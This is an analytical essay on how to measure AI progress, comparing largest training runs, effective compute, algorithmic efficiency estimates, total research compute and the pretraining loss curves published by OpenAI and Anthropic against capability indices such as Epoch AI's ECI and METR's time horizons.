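Statements from the labs can help show whether a lab is delaying a larger run by choice or because of a constraint, though companies have reasons to present a constraint as a plan. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in 2025 that a lab should get its algorithms right in smaller experiments before committing to a large run. That reason for delay ends once the experiments succeed. OpenAI made a clearer choice when it abandoned video generation. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Big Technology in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*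 that its core language models were the right bet. A company that believed pretraining no longer produced worthwhile gains might still say this, but it would be less likely to follow with its largest run ever.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that early trouble with Nvidia's hardware might have delayed very large models, but that the hardware was now working. Brockman answered "Yes, yes", though he may have been agreeing only that it was now working. He wouldn't discuss the new model's architecture, but he did confirm the GPU count. Claims like the GPU count are more useful than talk of strategy because outsiders can compare them with satellite images and chip deliveries.

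### Why a limit on run length would last

The time spent training frontier language models has also grown, by 1.4x a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI, which attributes about a third of compute growth since 2018 to longer runs. If compute grows 5x a year, a 1.4x increase in training time accounts for about a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts early has to use older chips and methods. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a fixed date and starts training L years before it. A longer run performs more operations, in proportion to L. But if hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, an earlier start makes each operation less useful, by a factor of e^(−gL). The value of the run is then proportional to

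L × e^(−gL)

which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central figures are 3x a year for methods and 1.35x a year for hardware, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own median. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress would bring the limit down. If methods improved 6x a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be less than six months.

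Developers may stop well short of the limit. By the same formula, a four-month run gets about 80% of the value of an 8.6-month run with less than half the computation. OpenAI's record runs have lengthened little so far. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra implies about 110. Compute grew 45-fold between the two models. Faster chips account for a factor of eight, more chips for a factor of four, and longer training and better utilisation together for the remaining 1.4.

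A late cluster sets the record back once, while a limit on run length slows its growth. If data centres grow 3.3x a year and runs lengthen by 1.4x a year, compute can grow 4.6x a year. When a cluster opens a year late, the record falls 4.6x below the trend line, but growth then resumes at the old rate, and a big enough cluster can close the gap in one step. When runs stop getting longer, growth drops to 3.3x a year and stays there, so the record is 1.4x below the trend line after one year, 2x after two and more than 5x after five.

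Extra chips could make up the difference, but data centres would have to grow 4.6x a year instead of 3.3x, or developers would have to train across several sites. Epoch AI says companies have done multi-site training only at smaller scales. Developers can also add new chips partway through a run, which reduces the disadvantage of starting early.

Spending trends don't yet rule out faster growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic. Hardware gets 1.35x cheaper each year, so the compute they can buy grows about 4x and 5.4x a year. The world's total AI computing capacity grew only 2.6x in the latest year measured, so OpenAI can keep up its pace only by using a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's share at 10–15% at the end of 2025. If both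 rates held, OpenAI would need all of the world's AI compute within four to five years from then.

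## Comparing compute measures with measured capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for what a model can do, which none of these compute figures measures. Epoch AI, which produces the index, found that the best ECI score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that, an acceleration of roughly 90%. The size of the largest training run was nearly flat at the time. The table uses the ECI scores from the same analysis.

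| Date | Best ECI score so far | Largest released run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2022 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | 2.5×10^24 (PaLM) |
| 14 March 2023 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 2.1×10^25 (GPT-4) |
| 9 April 2024 | 127.3 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 5.0×10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| 16 February 2025 | 142.3 (o1) | 5.0×10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| 18 November 2025 | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5×10^26 (Grok 4) |

From GPT-4's release to April 2024, the largest run grew 2.4-fold, but the best score rose only 1.5 points. Over the next ten months, the best score rose 15 points although the largest run didn't grow. Individual scores are uncertain, but the 90% intervals for GPT-4 Turbo (116.7 to 129.5) and o1 (139.9 to 143.8) are far apart, so the best score clearly rose.

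### How the index works

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two, because weak models score near zero on hard ones and strong models score near 100% on easy ones. To compare models that took different tests, Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

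score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. For example, the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML are about equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

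Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the actual scores. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The calculation doesn't use training compute or release dates, so comparing the ECI with compute isn't circular.

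### How strong the evidence for a break is

Epoch AI took the running maximum of scores from 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, which left 17 data points. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

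The evidence for the speed-up is moderate. The bent line's BIC is only 3.4 points lower than the straight line's, and the scale Lohn used requires a difference of 5 to 10 points for strong evidence. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the bent line had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% interval for the size of the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve that accelerates gradually.

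A search for bends can also find one that isn't there. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, tested a similar procedure on simulated data with no acceleration. On average, the procedure still reported an acceleration 38% of the time.

The estimated date is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The gap may exist because the two lines are required to meet. If scores jump, a continuous line can fit the jump only by starting to bend before it. At the estimated rates, a jump of about 3 points in September 2024 would move the bend back to April.

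Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement and fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of the non-reasoning models. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The acceleration therefore looks more like an effect of the arrival of reasoning models than a general speed-up in April 2024.

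### What METR's time horizons show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. Epoch AI lists METR's results next to its own estimates of training compute:

| Model | Release | Time horizon (minutes) | Training compute (FLOP) |
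|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 | 2.1×10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 | 3.4×10^24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 3.4×10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 110 | 5.0×10^26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 42 | 4.9×10^24 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 | 6.6×10^25 |

Training compute poorly predicts how these models rank by time horizon. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has eight times the time horizon of GPT-4 but used less than a quarter of the compute. GPT-5 has a slightly longer horizon than Grok 4 and used about an eighth of the compute. However, the intervals for their horizons overlap heavily (67 to 271 minutes for GPT-5, and 48 to 232 for Grok 4).

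Growth in time horizons also sped up in 2024, by 40% in October according to Epoch AI's fit. METR's researchers had earlier suggested that the doubling time fell from seven months to four, which would be a 75% acceleration. Time horizons generally agree closely with the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that models' capability scores alone explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of their time horizons.

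### Whether the tests could have produced the acceleration

Two measures that change slope in the same year may not be independent evidence of a change, because they could share a flaw. Around 2024, researchers introduced many new benchmarks in maths, programming and multi-step reasoning because the older ones had become too easy. Reasoning models are especially good at these subjects. If an index gives more weight to a subject just as models improve at it, the index will speed up even if average progress across all subjects doesn't.

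METR's tasks could produce a bend in another way. They range from very short software actions to jobs that take hours and consist of many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job 36% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 67% of the time. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like an acceleration once models are good enough for the long jobs to affect the results.

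The ECI partly corrects for this by giving each benchmark its own slope. But the correction works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve and one number can describe a model's capability. Neither assumption is exactly true. The curve also determines what counts as an equal step in capability, so the 90% figure depends partly on Epoch AI's choice of formula.

Epoch AI's 2026 report gives some support to these doubts. It found an acceleration in the ECI, in METR's time horizons and in an index of maths benchmarks, but none in an index based on WeirdML, which allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The WeirdML data start only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could have missed a real acceleration. But the three measures that sped up all lean towards maths and programming, where computers can check answers and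 reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration in those subjects is probably real, but there is much less evidence that other abilities sped up too.

### The largest run and the frontier trend

To test a measure of compute, we need to know how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same. Ho and colleagues estimated this from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family the same way. Their estimates average about 9 points on the ECI scale for each tenfold increase in compute, and range from 7 to 11 across the families.

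The largest run shows the most compute any developer has used to train a model. It does not reflect improvements in methods or any smaller training runs. The largest run grew 2.4 times between GPT-4 and o1. At an estimated 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, that growth would add about 3.5 points, but the best score rose 16.5. The estimate may be too low for weaker models, since Llama 2's score rises 19 points between its 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. Even at that rate, the larger run would account for only 7 of the 16.5 points.

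The models that set compute records in 2025 weren't the most capable ones either. Grok 3 used about nine times as much compute as any earlier known model, but it scored 138.7 on the ECI, below o1's 142.3. Grok 4 scored 147.4, slightly below the 148.8 of OpenAI's o3-pro, released a month earlier. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra set records for both compute and ECI score.

The frontier trend measures how quickly leading developers as a group are scaling up compute, so a single company's decision has little effect on it. Like the largest run, it omits improvements in methods. Compute growth of five times a year would add about 6.4 ECI points a year, which is most of the 8.3 points gained per year before April 2024 but less than half of the 15.5 gained per year afterwards. The frontier trend therefore fits the long-run rise in capability much better than the largest run does, but it doesn't explain the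 acceleration, which must have come from something else if compute kept growing at the same rate.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to include that something else. It multiplies training compute by the gain in compute efficiency since a reference year:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Suppose methods improve so that each year a developer needs a third as much compute to reach the same performance. If the largest run is GPT-4's size and a company repeats it after two years, the new run still uses 2.1×10^25 FLOP, so the largest run hasn't grown. But the company's methods are now 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient, which gives the new run an effective compute of 1.9×10^26 FLOP by the standards of the first year.

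The growth rates of compute and efficiency multiply. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more cautious figure of tenfold a year, the product of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for methods, rounded down.

Effective compute fits the first flat stretch much better than raw compute does. In the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, a threefold yearly gain multiplies efficiency by about 7. Combined with the growth in the largest run, that gives about 17 times as much effective compute, which accounts for about 11 of the 16.5 ECI points gained. This estimate may overstate compute's contribution because it assumes o1 used as much compute as the largest run, which nobody outside OpenAI can confirm. Efficiency would have had to grow about sixfold a year to account for the whole rise.

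Steady efficiency gains, like steady compute growth, can't produce a bend in the ECI trend. Combined growth of 15 times a year would add about 11 ECI points every year, which is too many before April 2024 and too few afterwards. If compute grew five times a year, efficiency would have to grow about 1.6 times a year before April 2024 and nearly 10 times a year afterwards to match the scores.

A perfect fit between effective compute and capability would prove nothing, because researchers usually estimate efficiency as whatever improvement compute doesn't explain, so the two can match by construction. Effective compute also omits the extra computation that reasoning models do while answering. If a model scores higher because it thinks for longer, the gain is counted as better training.

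### Where the threefold figure comes from

The usual source for a threefold yearly gain is Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measures performance by how well they predict text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, or 8 times over two years, compared with 9 times for a threefold yearly gain. Over two years, a halving time of 5 months would give a gain of 28 times, and one of 14 months would give 3.3 times.

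Later estimates disagree widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a gain of 3.2 times a year, based on the falling price of using open models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Ho and colleagues estimated 6 times a year from ECI scores, though their results for different Llama families ranged from 1 to 50 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year, including post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the highest central estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reconstructed the lowest gain, 2.1 times a year, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

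| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | – | 4.4× |
| Epoch AI (2024) | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× | 8× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× | 10× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 36× |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 10× | 2–50× | 100× |
| MIRI | 60× | – | 3,600× |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. MIRI looked at the smallest amount of compute needed to reach a level other models have already reached. A developer can do that with little compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A company trying to build the most capable model in the world has no better model to copy, so the sixtyfold rate doesn't apply to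 the frontier.

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate also has a problem, as one of its authors acknowledges in the 2026 article. It assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The best-funded developers may also have had the best methods, so the statistics can't easily separate the effects of funding and methods. The author cites an argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

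Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable round number for pretraining before 2024, but it is probably too low for progress since then. Any calculation that uses it should also show the results for twofold and tenfold a year, which compound to gains of 4 and 100 times over two years.

### Gains that depend on scale

The ninefold example also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models using both LSTMs, the standard type of network for language before 2017, and transformers, which replaced them. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

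The researchers extended these lines to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Balancing model size and data better, following the Chinchilla laws, gives another 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they included gives 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these make a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the first two changes, which help more as models get larger.

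If those proportions applied today, gains would mostly disappear when compute stopped growing. Removing 88% of a threefold yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, would leave a gain of 1.14 times a year, or 1.3 times over two years instead of 9. The usual formula for effective compute would then be badly wrong for periods when compute is flat, which is when people most want to use it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that multiplying compute by efficiency is a poor model but offers a less pessimistic reading of the evidence. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might instead look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount.

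The years after GPT-4 are some evidence for that view. ECI scores rose quickly while the largest run was nearly flat, so many of the gains can't have depended on larger runs. Epoch AI makes a similar point about 2025 and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis stopped at 2023 and didn't cover reasoning models, so their 88% figure shouldn't be applied to the methods behind the recent acceleration.

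Their total also depends on a long extrapolation. They trained LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and extended the lines by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the estimate. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, gives a total of 6,930 times, about twice the figure in the current paper. The importance of the transformer is just as uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits it with about 20%.

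### What small experiments say about frontier runs

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of better data from that of other improvements. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

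The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. A threefold yearly gain would have reached 729 times over the same period. The gap doesn't refute the threefold figure, because Patel and Han studied only public methods and left out post-training. They also didn't test synthetic data, which the leading companies use widely.

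The small size of the experiments is a bigger problem. GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as the largest of them, and GPT-6 Astra nearly 100 million times. Patel and Han doubt that their result holds for large models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text. A large model can learn more, and strict filtering could leave it with too little training text. The value of model improvements may also change with scale. Many of them keep long runs on huge clusters from failing, which barely matters in a run of 10^19 FLOP.

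Small experiments can also overstate an idea's benefit at large scale. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". But small experiments can change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a collection of finished commercial models. The two projects agree that changes to the transformer since its invention have made training only a few times more efficient, so data and post-training are likely sources of the rest of the gains. However, 12.0 and 3.7 aren't estimates for frontier runs.

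### A lab's total research compute

Companies find these improvements through experiments, and none of the measures so far includes the compute those experiments use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024, or about $500 million of $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

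The share is also low at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before going public in January 2026. It was 12.3% at Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and 22.6% at MiniMax. Much of MiniMax's figure comes from an uncertain estimate for its video model, and without its video models the share is about 12%.

When final training runs use such a small share of a company's compute, the largest run is a poor guide to the company's overall effort. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though its spending on research compute was still rising.

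The 10% figure is lower than the estimate by Cottier and colleagues that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which would make the final run at least a quarter of the total. The gap is partly because Cottier and colleagues counted the work on a particular model, while Denain and Wu include research that doesn't belong to any released model. Denain and Wu also measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs, a 9.6% share of spending would be about 17% of the FLOP.

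Total research compute is a better measure of effort than the other three. It is harder to judge as a predictor of capability, because companies disclose so little that there is no series to compare with the ECI for 2022–2026. It also omits what a company learns from others. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities, and the compute used to create those abilities isn't counted in MiniMax's total.

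### The case for raw compute

Raw compute predicts capability well when the differences in compute are large. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

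Mertens and colleagues compare an early frontier model, Llama 2 70B, with a later one, GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B came out four months after GPT-4 and used about a twenty-fifth of its compute. The study says that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, but even Epoch AI's higher estimate for GPT-4.5 is only about 250 times the total for Llama 2 70B. With the smaller ratio, compute would contribute about a third less to the improvement between the two models.

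Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. After adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile match the scores of those at the 10th with 1/41 of the compute. The study estimates that progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold over the period, which works out at about 3.5-fold a year, close to the usual threefold figure.

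These results are compatible with the largest run being a poor measure. In the study, a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score from 50% to about 69%, while a 2.4-fold increase, like the one during the first flat stretch, raises it to only 57%. Ordinary differences in efficiency between models easily hide an effect that small, but they are much less likely to hide the effect of a hundredfold increase.

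Raw compute also tracks capability well when methods stay the same. In Epoch AI's table, Llama 3.1 scores 115.5 with 8 billion parameters, 125.1 with 70 billion and 127.7 with 405 billion. Meta used similar methods for all three, so the larger training runs most likely explain the higher scores. Compute still matters when methods improve, because a company can apply the better methods to a larger run as well.

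Larger runs may be behind some of the progress in 2026. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos seemed to make six months of progress in two on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested a much larger model and an unusually big increase in training compute. But an outside conversion of Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale put Mythos at about 161, roughly on the existing trend, and Todd warned that a single model's result could be a fluke.

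METR has since examined whether AI research at Anthropic is speeding up. According to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders still can't tell how much of the company's progress came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

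## Using pretraining loss as the measure

Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts text it hasn't seen, and it falls when a developer does a larger run or uses better methods. A developer can measure it directly, whereas researchers have to infer effective compute from other data. Labs rarely shared their loss figures until late 2026, when OpenAI published its own on 22 November and Anthropic did so on 4 December.

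### How to calculate the loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate the loss, a developer takes held-out text, which the model never saw in training, and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the remaining steps, which are to take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

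loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a model has read "The sun rises" and the text continues "in the east". The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Error (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| east | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The errors add up to 2.30, so the loss is 0.77. The loss is also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

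Most of the room for improvement is in the tokens the model predicts poorly. Raising the probability of "in" from 0.25 to 0.5 would lower the loss by 0.23, while raising the probability of "the" from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower it by only 0.04. The loss can't reach zero, because text is never fully predictable. For example, the sentence could have continued with "slowly" or "at six".

The Chinchilla scaling laws give an approximate formula for the loss:

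loss ≈ E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and E is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a larger run raises N and D and shrinks the second and third terms. Better data and better methods lower the loss for the same N and D, in effect changing the constants.

The final loss doesn't show whether a developer changed the compute, the methods or both. Some methods also help more in larger runs, so an improvement can't always be divided clearly between the two.

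### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, all measured on the same held-out code from its codebase. The table shows the losses of some of these models and their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 reports the more precise losses and the scores.

| Model | Year | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | – |
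| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

In terms of probabilities, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token about 37%, GPT-4o gave it 40% and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it 47%. (These are geometric averages, which is what the loss measures.)

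Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was the exception, but OpenAI's next models returned to about GPT-4's level.

OpenAI's loss therefore also had a flat stretch, which lasted even longer than the first one in compute. This is probably partly because OpenAI was building smaller models. Cutting the number of parameters raises the loss unless a developer adds enough training text to compensate. Patel and Han write that developers now train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla balance calls for, because smaller models are cheaper to use in reinforcement learning and to serve. Developers that do this accept a higher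 loss than they could have reached with the same compute.

The flatness could also be partly an artefact of a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-4o uses a newer tokenizer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement of about 0.05, hidden by the change of units. An uncorrected change would affect comparisons between GPT-4 and later models, but not the fall during 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

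The test text is also narrow, since OpenAI's figures cover only one company's code, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures loss on 546 separate domains because an average over one body of text hides differences between kinds of language. A developer that adds more code to its training data will improve more on OpenAI's test than on novels or medical papers. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, later models from the same family might also predict it unusually well.

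### One delayed step or a steeper slope

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the released models and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. 机器之心 reports that METR put the speed-up at roughly four to ten times and found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

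A bend in the line could reflect either a lasting change or a one-off improvement that OpenAI spread over a few releases. gw, a LessWrong user, favours the second explanation, arguing in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released its accumulated research and compute together. Greg Brockman of OpenAI similarly described the company's Spud model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's bend.

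gw also thinks the timing fits. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large run takes three to four months, and gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. That would leave time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining, apply the saved-up research and do a few overlapping runs of increasing size. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it.

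The flat losses before 2026 and the compute record both support gw's account. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's next much larger run was GPT-6 Astra. But the improvement wasn't a single step. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.5 scored about as well as GPT-4.5, so roughly 0.115 of the total fall in loss of about 0.14 came after GPT-5.5. gw's account allows for several increases in scale, which makes it harder to disprove, because anyone can describe the next improvement as more catching up.

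If OpenAI was only catching up, neither of METR's two rates is OpenAI's normal pace. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a period that includes both the delay and the recovery. At that rate, a model released in November 2027 would have a loss of about 0.72. If the recent rate continued, its loss would be about 0.61. The unreleased model's loss is 0.732, already most of the way to 0.72. If OpenAI releases it soon and the next model improves by a similar amount within months, the catching-up explanation will be less convincing.

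#### How much of the fall extra compute can explain

Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI hasn't published one, but outside estimates give a rough idea of what it would show. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 while compute rose either 1.7 times or 5.5 times, depending on which of Epoch AI's two estimates for GPT-4.5 is used.

| Estimate for GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute | Expected fall to GPT-6.2 Astra | Actual fall |
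|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4×10^25 | 0.12 | 0.145 | 0.115 |
| 2.1×10^26 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.115 |

The calculation assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra used as much compute as estimated for GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI's methods were equally good for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Extra compute explains the entire fall in loss under the lower estimate but only about a fifth under the higher one, in which case better data or methods must account for the rest. Uncertainty about one model can therefore reverse the conclusion, so the published losses alone can't show that OpenAI's research sped up.

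#### Data that would settle the question

The most useful addition to OpenAI's chart would be each model's training compute and the date its pretraining ended. The chart plots released models by release date, so if the delay between training and release has shortened, the recent slope would be steeper than the underlying rate of progress.

Regular measurements of how much compute OpenAI's latest methods needed to reach a fixed loss would help even more, because they would show when the methods improved. A steady fall in the compute needed through 2024 and 2025 would support gw, since it would mean OpenAI had the better methods and hadn't yet used them in a large run. A fall that sped up in 2026 would point to faster research. The measurements would have to come from large runs as well as small ones, because some methods help mainly at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms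 cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls on AI companies to publish data on their algorithmic progress, and thinks they probably already measure it every few months.

Losses on other kinds of text would show whether the improvement is specific to code. They would also help test the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible.

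### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's disclosure by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models since Claude 1, which run from 0.313 down to 0.225. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the labs' curves are comparable, because each lab uses its own data and units. Claude 1 was not a better model than GPT-6.2 Astra, even though its loss was far below Astra's 0.761.

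The choice of units alone can greatly change the loss reported for the same predictions. If a token averages four characters, a loss of 0.90 per token is 0.225 per character, or 0.32 per character using base-two instead of natural logarithms. O'Shei (2026) makes the related point in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that two equally capable models can have very different losses if their tokenizers have vocabularies of different sizes.

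Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove most of the tokenizer problem, but the test data would still differ. Code is more predictable than most prose because it is full of repeated names and fixed syntax. Even a shared test wouldn't be entirely fair, because it would favour the lab whose training data resembled it more closely. Patel and Han varied the training data in their experiments, so they avoided comparing losses.

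Percentage changes remove a constant difference in units, so we can use them to roughly compare the two curves. OpenAI's loss fell by about 2% a year before METR's bend and about 17% a year after it. The table shows annual rates calculated from the losses that 机器之心 lists for Anthropic. It includes two rates for Fable 5.2 because 机器之心 dates the model to September 2026, but Anthropic announced its release in November.

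| Models compared | Period | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2023 to February 2025 | 0.313 to 0.279 | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | February 2025 to April 2026 | 0.279 to 0.250 | 9% |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 | April to September 2026 (or November) | 0.250 to 0.237 | 12% (or 9%) |
| Two unreleased models | August to November 2026 | 0.238 to 0.225 | 20% |

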